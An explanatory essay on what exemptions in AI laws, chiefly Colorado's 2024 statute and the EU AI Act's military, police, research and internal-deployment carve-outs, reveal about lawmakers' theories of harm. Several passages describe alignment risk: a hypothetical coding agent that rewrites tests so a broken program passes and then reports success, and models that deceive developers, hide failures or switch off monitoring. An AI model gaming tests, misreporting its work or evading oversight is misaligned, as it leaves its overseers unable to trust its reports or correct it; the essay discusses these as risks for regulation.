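# What exemptions in AI laws reveal about lawmakers' theories of harm

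## What an exemption can show about a lawmaker's theory of harm

Laws on artificial intelligence can require the people who build or use AI systems to test them, keep records of how they work, label what they produce or report when they go wrong. Most of these laws also contain exemptions, or carve-outs, which are provisions that free a technology, use, actor or stage of development from a duty the law would otherwise impose. Lawmakers seldom explain why they exempt one thing and not something similar, but their choice can be a clue to how they think AI does harm.

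The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), a statute against discrimination by AI, set duties for "high-risk" systems. Those are systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and on what terms. The statute lists eighteen technologies that do not count as high-risk, including calculators, spreadsheets, firewalls and video games with AI in them. The first item is anti-fraud technology, as long as it does not use facial recognition.

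A law might exempt fraud-detection software that looks for odd patterns in card payments but regulate software that checks faces. For that distinction to make sense, someone would have to believe, roughly, that the payment software does little harm to the people it checks, or enough good to be worth leaving alone, while the face-checking software makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others and harms those it mistakes for fraudsters. On this view, the danger comes from the method of identification rather than from the search for fraud itself. An implicit theory of harm is an unstated account of this kind, under which a given exemption would make sense.

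The same wording also fits rival explanations, which are reasons for an exemption other than a belief about harm. A bank may have asked for the exemption and a civil liberties group for the condition, or a drafter may have copied the whole line from another state's bill. The common rival explanations are limited legal power, bargaining, cost and overlap with another law.

The cases come from the EU, the United States and China. The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and binds companies in all twenty-seven member states directly. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst) describes it as mainly a product safety law, with bans on a few practices, heavier duties for high-risk systems and a part on general-purpose models that was drafted later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. In the United States, the states pass most of the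 AI laws. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Colorado's statute covers decisions about individuals, while California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, the ones that take the most computation to train. In China, government agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration write binding rules themselves, including rules that require labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

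### Kinds of exemption

Lawmakers have several ways of leaving something out, and they do not all carry the same information.

| Kind | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from scope | A whole field falls outside the law | The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used solely for military purposes |
| Definition | A key term leaves some cases out | "Algorithmic discrimination" in the Colorado General Assembly's 2024 statute leaves out a company's own testing for bias |
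| Size or computation threshold | Actors or models below a set figure are free of the duty | California's frontier law covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computation |
| Conditional exemption | The exemption lapses when a stated fact holds | Colorado's anti-fraud item lapses if the tool uses facial recognition |
| Deemed compliance | Meeting one law counts as meeting another | In Colorado, an impact assessment done for another law counts if it is reasonably similar in scope and effect |
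| Exception to a ban | A forbidden practice is lawful in named cases | EU police may use live facial recognition in public places to look for abduction victims |
| Postponed date | The duty starts later | Colorado put off its duties from February 2026 to June 2026 at the earliest, as Curl and Rozenshtein note |

Conditions tend to be the most informative exemptions, because whoever wrote the condition had to choose one fact that determines whether the exemption applies. Postponed dates are among the least informative, because legislators can vote for another few months whether they think a duty is essential or pointless. Thresholds are somewhere in between. A threshold may mark the point where lawmakers think danger begins, or lawmakers may have chosen it only because it is easy to count and eases the burden on small firms.

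The form of an exemption can also mislead. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Exceptions* (1991) that there is no logical difference between a rule with an exception and a narrower rule without one. Which one a drafter writes often depends on whether the language happens to have a word that covers only the intended cases. Colorado's statute, for example, defines an AI system as any machine-based system that "infers from the inputs" how to generate outputs. Someone could read that to include spreadsheets, so they were put on the list of exemptions. This required only a worry that the definition was too wide, not a theory that spreadsheets are harmless. The mere presence of an exception is therefore limited evidence of a theory of harm, which is a reason to look at how the exception draws its line and what falls on either side.

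### Four steps

To infer a theory of harm from any exemption, an analyst first states exactly what is exempt and from which duty. The analyst then reconstructs the causal chain from AI to harm that would make the exemption sensible, and lists other explanations for the exemption. The last step is to look for evidence that distinguishes lawmakers' belief in that causal chain from the other explanations.

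Colorado's clause shows why the first step has to come before the others. Under a second condition that applies to the whole list, a listed technology loses its exemption if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision. But a system that does neither was never high-risk. Read literally, the list frees nobody from any duty, and an anti-fraud tool has the same legal position whether or not it uses facial recognition. The list's most likely use is reassurance, since the maker of a firewall can point to the word "firewall". This matters for the later steps because wording that changes nobody's duties is easier to add or concede than wording that does.

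For the second step, it helps to write out each link in the causal chain so that it can be checked against evidence. In Colorado's case, a business scans a customer's face, the software wrongly matches the face to someone on a list, such errors affect some groups more often than others, and the business turns the customer away. Each link is a factual claim that legislators might or might not have believed. A chain like this can also be too simple. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) objects that risk-based AI rules assume stable, linear causes, when firms adapt to the rules and push harm into places the rules do not cover. The paper argues from systems theory and offers no measurements of how often this happens. But the concern is a fair one for exemptions, because firms can see from each exemption which label they would need to qualify for it.

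Limited legal power is a leading alternative explanation for exemptions in Europe. The EU has only the powers its treaties give it, and as Kaminski and Selbst explain, internal security stays with the member states. An EU exclusion in that field may therefore reflect the treaties rather than anyone's view of the danger. Bargaining is a plausible explanation everywhere. In December 2024, seven months after Colorado's statute passed, the software industry association BSA (2024) proposed rewording the definition of a high-risk system, which determines who owes the statute's duties.

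Four kinds of evidence do most of the work in the last step.

**Stated purposes.** EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the binding articles. Kaminski and Selbst compare them to a formalised legislative history and stress that the EU's top court reads the articles in their light, so they carry legal weight that American legislative history often lacks. They are still negotiated, and a recital can give a respectable reason for a clause that someone wanted on other grounds. US state laws sometimes begin with a declaration of findings. Colorado's AI statute begins with definitions instead, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Protecting the Privacy of an Individual's Biometric Data* (2024), from the same session, finds that facial recognition misidentifies people of colour, women, children, the elderly and transgender people at higher rates, and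 that businesses have refused service to people whom it wrongly matched to photos of suspected shoplifters. These findings closely match the causal chain above. Six of the nine legislators who sponsored the AI statute also sponsored the biometric one, though the AI statute's lead sponsor in the Senate, Robert Rodriguez, did not.

The Colorado bill, as first printed, exempted calculators and spreadsheets but had no anti-fraud exemption. Neither did the Judiciary Committee's rewrite, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024). The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024) includes the exemption, along with its condition. Its addition after the bill was under way suggests bargaining, but lawmakers' beliefs about harm may also have played a part. If one side asked for the exemption and the other would agree only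 with the condition attached, the condition shows what the other side was worried about.

The more unusual the condition on an exemption, the fewer motives can explain it. Copied conditions are a large exception. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2* (2025) exempts "any anti-fraud technology that does not make use of facial recognition technology". Two legislatures are unlikely to have come up with that wording independently. Whether one copied the other or both copied a third source, the wording is good evidence of the first author's motives and weaker evidence of the motives of those who adopted it later.

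When a lobby, a court or a later legislature attacks an exemption, its defenders have to explain its purpose, and their first concessions show what they valued least. Courts can also force legislatures to add exemptions. Judges have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California partly because of their effect on satire. If a legislature then exempts satire, it may only be obeying the court.

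### Weighing the evidence

Most exemptions fit both a belief and a rival, so the useful question is how much better they fit one than the other. Bayes' theorem puts this in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(exemption given the belief) ÷ P(exemption given the rival)

The odds before, or prior odds, are how much more likely the belief seemed than the rival explanation before anyone looked at the exemption. The two probabilities are how likely lawmakers would have been to write this exemption if they held the belief, and how likely if only the rival explanation applied.

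Suppose a legislature exempts all anti-fraud tools without conditions. With invented numbers, lawmakers who thought the tools harmless might do this with probability 0.6, while lawmakers who had no view about harm and only wanted the banks' support might do it with probability 0.5. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.2, so someone who began at even odds would end up about 55 per cent confident that the lawmakers thought the tools harmless. The exemption would therefore be very weak evidence of that belief.

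If the exemption includes the facial recognition condition, lawmakers who thought face matching was the dangerous part might write it with probability 0.4. Lawmakers who only wanted to please the banks would have little reason to add the condition, so their probability might be 0.05. The ratio is 8, so even odds become 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89 per cent that the lawmakers held that belief about face matching. Lawmakers who held it are less likely to write the conditional exemption than the plain one (0.4 against 0.6), but the conditional exemption is far better evidence of the belief because lawmakers who only wanted to please the banks would rarely write it.

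The result depends heavily on which rival explanation the theory of harm is compared with. A drafter who copies a neighbour's list of exemptions also copies the condition, so copying might produce the clause with the same probability, 0.4. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and the odds do not change. Rivals are listed separately because a clause can be strong evidence against one and worthless against another.

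A belief and a rival explanation can both lie behind a clause, as when two sides bargain over a danger they both take seriously. The odds between them then show, at best, which mattered more. The strengths of two pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the pieces are independent once the belief or the rival is taken as given. Colorado's condition and the findings in its biometric law came from overlapping groups of people in the same few months, so counting each at full strength would count some of the same evidence twice. Nobody can measure these probabilities in practice, and words like "barely" or "strongly" are usually enough. The rule is useful because it reminds us to ask how likely the clause would have been if nobody had believed the theory.

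### Where the method comes from, and where it can fail

The second step draws most on the work of the political theorist Carol Bacchi. In *Analysing Policy* (2009), she works backwards from a policy to the problem it implies, using the question "What's the problem represented to be?" If a government responds to the shortage of women in senior jobs with training courses for women, it represents the problem as women's lack of training and leaves hiring practices alone. Bacchi also asks what a policy treats as unproblematic, and an exemption is an unusually explicit answer. But she looks for the assumptions built into policies and deliberately does not try to recover what policymakers had in mind. Her method also has no test for whether a policy reflects an assumption or has another explanation. Someone who uses it alone will find a theory of harm in every exemption, including the one for spreadsheets.

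American courts make a similar inference when they test laws that restrict speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. California said it wanted to protect children from harm, but the Court pointed out that the state had not restricted other violent media, such as cartoons, and let children have the games with a parent's consent. A law that leaves out so much of what would cause the supposed harm is "underinclusive", which casts doubt on whether the state is really pursuing its stated purpose. Such gaps can discredit the stated purpose without identifying the real one. Courts also do not treat every gap as suspicious. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Court upheld a restriction on fundraising by judicial candidates despite its gaps, and said that a state need not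 address every part of a problem at once, so a legislature may exempt something only because it has not dealt with it yet.

The economist George Stigler offers the main rival explanation for exemptions. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He tested this partly on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, where railways and farmers wanted opposite things. On his account, an exemption is either a concession made to get the law passed or a benefit won by those who gain from it, so we should look for its cause among them. But somebody gains from almost every exemption, so finding a beneficiary is weak evidence, only slightly more likely if Stigler's explanation is right than if it is wrong. Evidence that the beneficiary asked for the clause and that someone gave way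 is much stronger.

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Kaminski argued that treating AI as a matter of risk regulation is itself a substantive policy choice. In this account, risk regulation typically assumes that people will adopt the technology despite its harms, and tries to fix it so that they can. It works best for harms that can be quantified, and tends to overlook other harms and the people who suffer them, often marginalised groups. If Kaminski is right, lawmakers may exempt a system from a duty because they think the duty would not improve it enough to be worth imposing, even if they do not think the system is safe. Exemptions also cannot show how lawmakers thought about a harm if the law imposes no duty concerning it, because there is no duty to grant an exemption from.

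*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of which risks American states noticed. It coded all eighteen reports that state AI committees had published and compared the risks in them with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue built from 65 research documents. Half the reports mentioned systems that perform worse for some groups, compared with 17 per cent of the research documents. The committees framed harm as individual rather than systemic. To address algorithmic bias, for example, they asked for risk assessments of models but did not address the inequalities in policing, finance or housing that the models learn from. None of the reports mentioned the risk of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, which appears in 48 per cent of the research documents.

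That zero is striking, but it is easy to read too much into it. The research documents are in the catalogue because they classify AI risks, so they would naturally mention more of them, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. Committees also only advise the legislatures that vote on laws, and in two states their silence was a poor predictor of what the legislature did. California and Illinois both have reports in the sample, and both later passed frontier AI laws that require developers to report critical safety incidents.

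### Alignment-relevant risk

The risk missing from those reports is one kind of alignment-relevant risk, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, including by deceiving them or defeating their controls. For example, a company might tell an AI agent to repair a program until it passes its tests. The agent might instead rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes, then report that the job is done.

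In Colorado's law, the harm comes from a decision about a person, who can in principle complain. In the coding example, which involves no applicant, the system misled the people in charge of it, and they may not find out. This harm can also happen inside the developer's offices, before any customer has the product. Lawmakers concerned with the first kind of harm have little reason to cover tests, research or internal tools, and could exempt all of them without feeling that they had given anything up. Those exemptions would be the hardest to grant for lawmakers concerned with the second kind.

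## The EU exclusion for military and national security uses

The EU AI Act does not cover AI that armies and intelligence services use for military or national security purposes, even if the software helps them choose whom to kill. Limits on the EU's powers under its treaties partly explain this exclusion, and they are a simpler explanation than the idea that lawmakers worried least about the most lethal uses of AI.

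### What Article 2(3) leaves out

Article 2(3) excludes from the Act AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also excludes systems that are not supplied in the EU if their output is used there only for those purposes, as when a European army receives a list of targets from software in another country. More generally, the article preserves member states' powers over national security. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Digital Omnibus did not change these provisions.

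The exclusion depends on what a system is used for, not on who uses it. The Act does not cover a private contractor that an intelligence agency hires to pick out faces in a crowd, but it does cover a police force that uses the same software to find burglars. It also covers Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency, according to the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

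The word "exclusively" matters most for systems with mixed purposes. Suppose a company sells one face recognition system to both an intelligence service and a police force. Under *Recital 24*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, the company must make that system comply with the Act, but the Act does not cover the intelligence service's use of it for national security. The Act also does not cover an army's military use of an ordinary civilian product.

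The boundary between national security and police work is harder to identify. The EU's Court of Justice defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, which includes preventing terrorism but not, for example, improving road safety. The threat must be serious and either present or foreseeable. Public security, which the Act covers, concerns the general and permanent risk of unrest or serious crime. Vogiatzoglou (2024) points out in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* that nobody can apply that distinction in advance, when a developer is putting a product on the market.

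### A camera system that changes hands

The Act does not apply, for example, to cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a list if the company that builds them supplies them only to an army, which uses them to watch for saboteurs near a base.

A year later, the army lends the cameras to the local police for a street festival. The Act now applies, even if the loan lasts only a weekend. The police must make sure the system complies, and the European Commission expects them to check before they use it. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, think a repurposed military system would probably count as high-risk, which would bring heavier duties under the Act.

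The ban on live face recognition in public places also applies to the police. They may not use the cameras to catch shoplifters. If someone kidnaps a child at the festival, the police may use them to search for that child, as long as national law allows it, they have assessed the effect on fundamental rights, and a court or independent authority has approved the search. In an emergency, they can start the search without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results.

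If the domestic intelligence service then borrows the cameras to look for a terrorist cell that is about to attack, that use is again outside the Act. If the company later sells the cameras to police forces as well, it has to make the product itself comply.

The arrangement is weakest when the army lends a system to the police, who have to vouch for software whose training data the army may treat as secret. Nothing in Recital 24 obliges the army to share its records. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi makes a similar objection in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), saying that by the time a system reaches civilian use, regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data and trained the models. It is unclear how often military systems move into civilian use in Europe. Ajanovic describes a steady demand for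 adapting military technology to other fields, but Hensoldt, a defence company that also makes dual-use AI, told Besliu that its mission computers and military sensors had not gone into civilian use.

### Limited power, or trust in other rules

Recital 24 gives two kinds of reason for the exclusion. The first is that the EU's power is limited, since Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. The second is that other rules suit these uses better. The recital calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force and other military uses, and for national security it cites national rules and the special needs of the work. Nothing in the recital suggests that lawmakers thought these uses were safe, so the belief to test is that other rules already controlled them.

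Some of those rules do exist. Constantino and van der Linden cite a 2017 Dutch law that requires the intelligence services to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms, much as the AI Act does for high-risk systems. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory" for defence systems. Vogiatzoglou explains that data protection law can also apply to intelligence work, for instance when a private company originally collected the data.

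But the Dutch law covers only one of the EU's twenty-seven member states, and Constantino and van der Linden doubt that international humanitarian law deters many armies, because it is enforced years later, if at all. These rules make it plausible that lawmakers trusted other controls, but they are weaker evidence that lawmakers did, because a government that simply wanted to avoid restrictions would have cited the same rules.

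The treaty explanation is also incomplete. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about telecoms companies storing personal data for security purposes, the Court of Justice held that EU rules still apply when a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers. Vogiatzoglou reads the ruling as exempting only purely governmental activity. The AI Act also exempts private companies that do security work, so it arguably goes further than the Court allowed. Constantino and van der Linden likewise use the ruling to argue that the treaty did not require the exemption.

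Vogiatzoglou thinks a future ruling could bring the exclusion back into line with the case law. This is disputable, because lawmakers may leave a field unregulated even when they have the power to regulate it. But if the treaty let them cover private contractors and they chose not to, limited power cannot fully explain the exclusion.

The history suggests that national governments wanted the extra freedom. In 2021, after the Court's ruling, member states sought almost the same wording in a proposed law on electronic privacy. Governments also obtained a broad national security exclusion in an AI convention of the Council of Europe, a separate organisation whose main human rights treaty has no such exclusion. Article 4(2) does not apply to the Council, so governments that asked for the same freedom there probably wanted it for its own sake. They could have wanted it whether they thought military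 AI was safe or dangerous, so the exclusion is poor evidence of either belief.

### Exceptions for the police

The Act's limits on police use of AI are a better test because the EU did have the power to set them. Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU make rules on personal data, and the European Commission names it as the legal basis for three of the Act's bans as they apply to the police, although Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs.

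| What the Act bans | What police may still do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition and similar identification in public places | Search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; find suspects in listed serious crimes | A national law and approval from a court or independent authority |
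| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone | Use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime | Verifiable facts already link the person to the crime |
| Using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Categorise biometric data for law enforcement | None in the clause, whose meaning is disputed |

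The Act forbids the police from using face recognition to look for a shoplifter but allows them to use it to look for a kidnapped child, even though it makes the same kinds of mistake in both searches. Lawmakers explain in Recital 33 that the public interest in a few kinds of search outweighs the risk to people's rights. The exception therefore cannot rest on a belief that the technology is harmless in the permitted cases.

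The safeguards are a better guide to the harm lawmakers feared. Police may use live identification only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for, with limits on time and place. They may not make a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based on the system's output alone. The Commission also explains that the ban doesn't cover passport gates because a traveller steps up to the gate and takes part in the check, while a camera on a station ceiling can scan large numbers of people who take no part. The theory of harm seems to be that scanning crowds threatens everyone in them, that wrong matches add to the harm, and that police would scan too widely unless a court or similar authority stopped them.

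The ban's restriction to live systems fits this theory less well. The ban applies if police scan everyone entering a concert, but not if they film the audience and run face recognition on the recording after a crime, even though the software processes just as many faces. Lawmakers may have thought it worse to track people as they move, or police may have been unwilling to give up searching recorded footage.

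Bargaining played a part. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors and found that France had engineered amendments that would let police and border officials get around the ban on AI surveillance in public places. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reports that Italy, Hungary, Sweden and at least five other states supported France, and that Greece lobbied for live biometric analysis of citizens, refugees and asylum seekers.

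The police lobbied too. *Automating Authority*, a 2025 report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, quotes an internal document on the European Clearing Board, an informal body that senior police officers set up. According to the document, the board's lobbying "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act", including on remote biometrics. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence, but the final Act contains exceptions of the kind the board wanted.

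Lobbying by police and governments explains why the exceptions exist, but not the conditions that make them harder to use: court approval, the 24-hour limit and the rule that a suspect's crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Like Colorado's facial recognition condition, these more likely came from people who feared a particular harm, in this case mass surveillance. The military exclusion has no such conditions, and lawmakers with little power over armies would have written something like it whatever they believed. They did have power over the police, and they chose to allow live identification within limits when they could have banned it outright or allowed it freely.

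The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added to the list of bans AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It left the police exceptions unchanged, but this is only weak evidence that lawmakers were content with them, because the changes had a different aim.

Police could try to avoid the conditions by claiming to protect national security. Investigate Europe warns that climate protests could come under AI surveillance in this way. In 2025, Hungary criminalised participation in Pride events and used facial recognition against protesters. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* describes this as a possible breach of the ban, but notes that Hungary had not invoked the national security exemption. A year after the bans took effect in February 2025, no authority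 had announced any action to enforce them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### General-purpose models in defence use

The military exclusion is not evidence that lawmakers dismissed the alignment risk that AI might escape its operators' control. Lawmakers who feared this would have had good reason to cover military systems, but the treaty and the governments' wish to avoid restrictions explain the exclusion well enough. The police safeguards are also little evidence of lawmakers' views on this risk, because they deal with wrong matches and overreach by officials, and face-matching software gives lawmakers little reason to think about a system that works against its own users.

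The risk is more relevant to general-purpose models, which can write code, summarise intelligence or act as agents. The Act treats a model as separate from the systems that people build on it, and the military exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only systems. Article 2's two research exclusions mention both systems and models, so the drafters knew how to exempt models.

The provider of a general-purpose model takes on duties when it first supplies the model in the EU. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for older models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). If a company already sells a model in the EU, the wording of the exclusion does not cancel its duties when a defence ministry becomes a customer.

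A model made only for defence is a less certain case. Read literally, the Act still binds a company that sells one in the EU, because the exclusion does not mention models. A member state could argue that the same article protects its powers over national security. If a ministry trains its own model and never supplies it to anyone, the duties probably do not apply, since nobody has placed the model on the market. A model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and supplies that system. The Act leaves open whether this holds if the system is exclusively military.

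The duties that still apply cover only part of the danger. The provider of a model with systemic risk has to test it and report serious incidents, but a ministry that connects the model to a weapon or an intelligence database has no duties under the Act for that use. If the model hides a failure from the ministry's staff, the provider may never find out about it and so could not report it.

There is some public evidence that armed forces use or want such models. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports that commercial foundation models, another name for general-purpose models, were already coming into military use by 2024. In March 2026, Besliu reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had resisted pressure from the Pentagon to remove safeguards against their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic had set those limits itself, and a customer can press a company to drop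 its own limits.

The evidence about Europe is thinner. Besliu names two projects that the EU's defence fund supports: an €18 million one on AI for military settings with little data and a €13.5 million one on managing cyber incidents in military networks. Besliu does not say whether either project uses a general-purpose model, and reports no case of a model deceiving its military users or defeating their controls, though this does not show that none has occurred. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence out of its survey partly because governments often do not publish their rules for it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. Outsiders would probably have the same difficulty with incidents.

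## The EU exclusions for research, testing and unreleased models

Most duties under the EU AI Act begin only when a company supplies an AI system to someone or starts to use it, so a company can design, train and test a system for years before it has to document anything for a regulator. Two exclusions in Article 2 exempt this earlier work and systems used only for scientific research. It is much less clear how the Act applies when a company builds a powerful model and lets only its own staff use it.

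### Science and product development

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models built and used only for scientific research and development, along with their output. The legal commentary chapter *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) gives the example of a model that Google DeepMind built with a medical institute to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any AI system or model, including one that a company means to sell, but only until the company places it on the market or puts it into service.

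Lawmakers explain in the EU AI Act's *Recital 25*, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, that the Act should support innovation, respect the freedom of science and not undermine research and development. They also limit the science exclusion by keeping any other AI system used for research under the Act. The maker of a commercial chatbot therefore remains subject to the Act when a biologist uses the chatbot to analyse data.

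Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, under which research is scientific if it uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, and product-oriented if it aims to develop a product or improve production. Applied to AI, this suggests classifying research by its scale and purpose. An experiment on a small model to find out how neural networks compute would be scientific, while work on using a company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

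Neither question always has a clear answer, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but purely scientific. A discovery about how models learn may become the basis of a product a year later. EU data protection law also uses a much broader concept of scientific research, which includes technological development and privately funded work. If a court preferred that concept, more commercial AI research might qualify for the exclusion.

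Constantino and van der Linden worry that an organisation could abuse the research exemption by running a risk-scoring model to decide whom to investigate, calling it research because it wants to see the results, and never telling the people it investigated. Companies and researchers also find it hard to tell what counts as research. Interoperable Europe, a platform of the European Commission, reports that they have asked for more detailed guidance on how the research exemptions work in practice.

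### Tests on the public

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If a company tries out hiring software on actual applicants, the Act applies even though the software is not yet for sale. Article 60 permits such tests of high-risk systems, but an authority generally has to approve the company's plan, and the people involved have to give informed consent. The company must finish within six months unless it gets an extension.

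The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), widened this permission and left both research exclusions unchanged. Article 60 used to cover only a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, but now also lets companies test AI in products such as medical devices and toys. A new Article 60a lets each member state allow tests of AI in cars, aircraft, trains and machinery. A state that allows these tests must notify the Commission of its rules, and every tester must agree a plan with an authority. Lawmakers therefore made it easier to test AI on the public under supervision, but still required no supervision of laboratory tests.

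### A theory from product safety

These rules make sense if AI harms people only once it reaches them, whether someone sells it to them, uses it on them or tests it on them. On that theory, laboratory work is safe because the developer can still find and fix mistakes, and the time to check a system is when it is released.

EU product-safety law works in much the same way. If a toaster catches fire in the factory, workplace safety rules apply. Product law applies once the manufacturer sells a toaster. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, "putting into service" happens when an end user first uses the product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three assumptions that AI laws have inherited from this tradition: that development and deployment are separate phases, that the risk comes from use outside the company, and that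 duties should begin at market entry. Lawmakers could have drawn on other traditions. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their trial plans to the US Food and Drug Administration before the trials begin.

Lawmakers could have arrived at these rules without holding the theory. Drafters who started from product law would have ended up with a market trigger without thinking about laboratories. The EU's limited legal power may also have played a part. The Omnibus, like much of the AI Act, rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article lets the EU harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market, and a sale is easier to connect with that market than an experiment is.

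Another reason Article 2(8) is weak evidence is that, as Pistillo points out, it covers the time before any deployment, when the Act would not usually apply under Article 2(1) anyway. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained neither research exclusion. The numbering in a later draft, which Algolia's *Article 2* reproduces, suggests that negotiators inserted them into an existing text. Like Colorado's list of exempt technologies, Article 2(8) may exist mainly to reassure.

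The exception for real-world testing is better evidence of the theory, because lawmakers could not have arrived at it by copying a rule that takes effect when a product goes on the market. They had to decide that testing on the public poses a danger that laboratory testing does not. They repeated the distinction in 2026, when they banned AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent. Under recital 12 of the Omnibus, the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. It applies when they supply or put into service a system that makes the banned images, or when someone uses a system to make them.

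The comparison with chemicals also shows that the theory takes containment for granted. REACH treats research as scientific only if it is done under controlled conditions, meaning that the laboratory has measures in place to limit people's exposure to the substance. Neither Article 2(6) nor Article 2(8) requires a developer to contain anything. Recital 25 says only that research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards and other EU law. But an AI system with internet access can affect people outside the building before it is released.

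Lawmakers had given such dangers some thought. Recital 110 lists models "training other models" among the possible sources of systemic risk, and a company can do that entirely in private. But lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models late, to a law that already had a market trigger, and they may simply have kept it.

### Whether a company's own use counts

Internal deployment, using an AI system only within the organisation that developed it, is normal practice. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. According to the evaluation group METR, companies' best internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Internal versions can also be less restricted. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can change the company's code or start training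 runs.

Pistillo's argument that the Act covers internal deployment begins with AI systems. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that put an AI system into service, which Article 3(11) defines as supplying it for first use to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". The Act does not define "supply", but Pistillo takes it to mean making something available, as in other EU product laws. On that reading, a company that gives a coding assistant to engineers in its Paris office has put it into service, even if nobody outside the company sees it.

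Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act covers a general-purpose model only when its provider places it on the market, and does not mention putting a model into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A reader could reasonably conclude that the Act does not cover a model that never leaves the company. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* loosely supports that conclusion, because it describes the exempt work as whatever happens before a system or model is "released on the market".

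Pistillo has three replies. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include making a model available for use in the provider's own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models do list a model used for internal processes among their examples of placing on the market. But Pistillo doubts this reading, because it would leave almost no difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

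He finds Recital 97 more persuasive. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools, files and computing power to do much useful work, so nearly every model in serious internal use is part of a system.

His third reply is that otherwise the Act would, oddly, cover a company's internal use of weak, specialised systems but not of its most capable models. Other commentators have described the duties for models as a "light" version of those for systems, so lawmakers may have been content with such a gap.

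Recital 97 also contains an exemption that Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties for models do not apply if a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. These conditions show that lawmakers had in mind customers and people whose rights the model might affect. The exemption does not lapse merely because the model deceives its developers or switches off their monitoring.

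Recital 97 contains both the rule that brings internal models under the Act and the exemption for some of them. The EU's Court of Justice does not let recitals override articles, so a company could argue that Recital 97 cannot add a case that Article 2(1)(a) leaves out. A regulator could make the same argument against the exemption.

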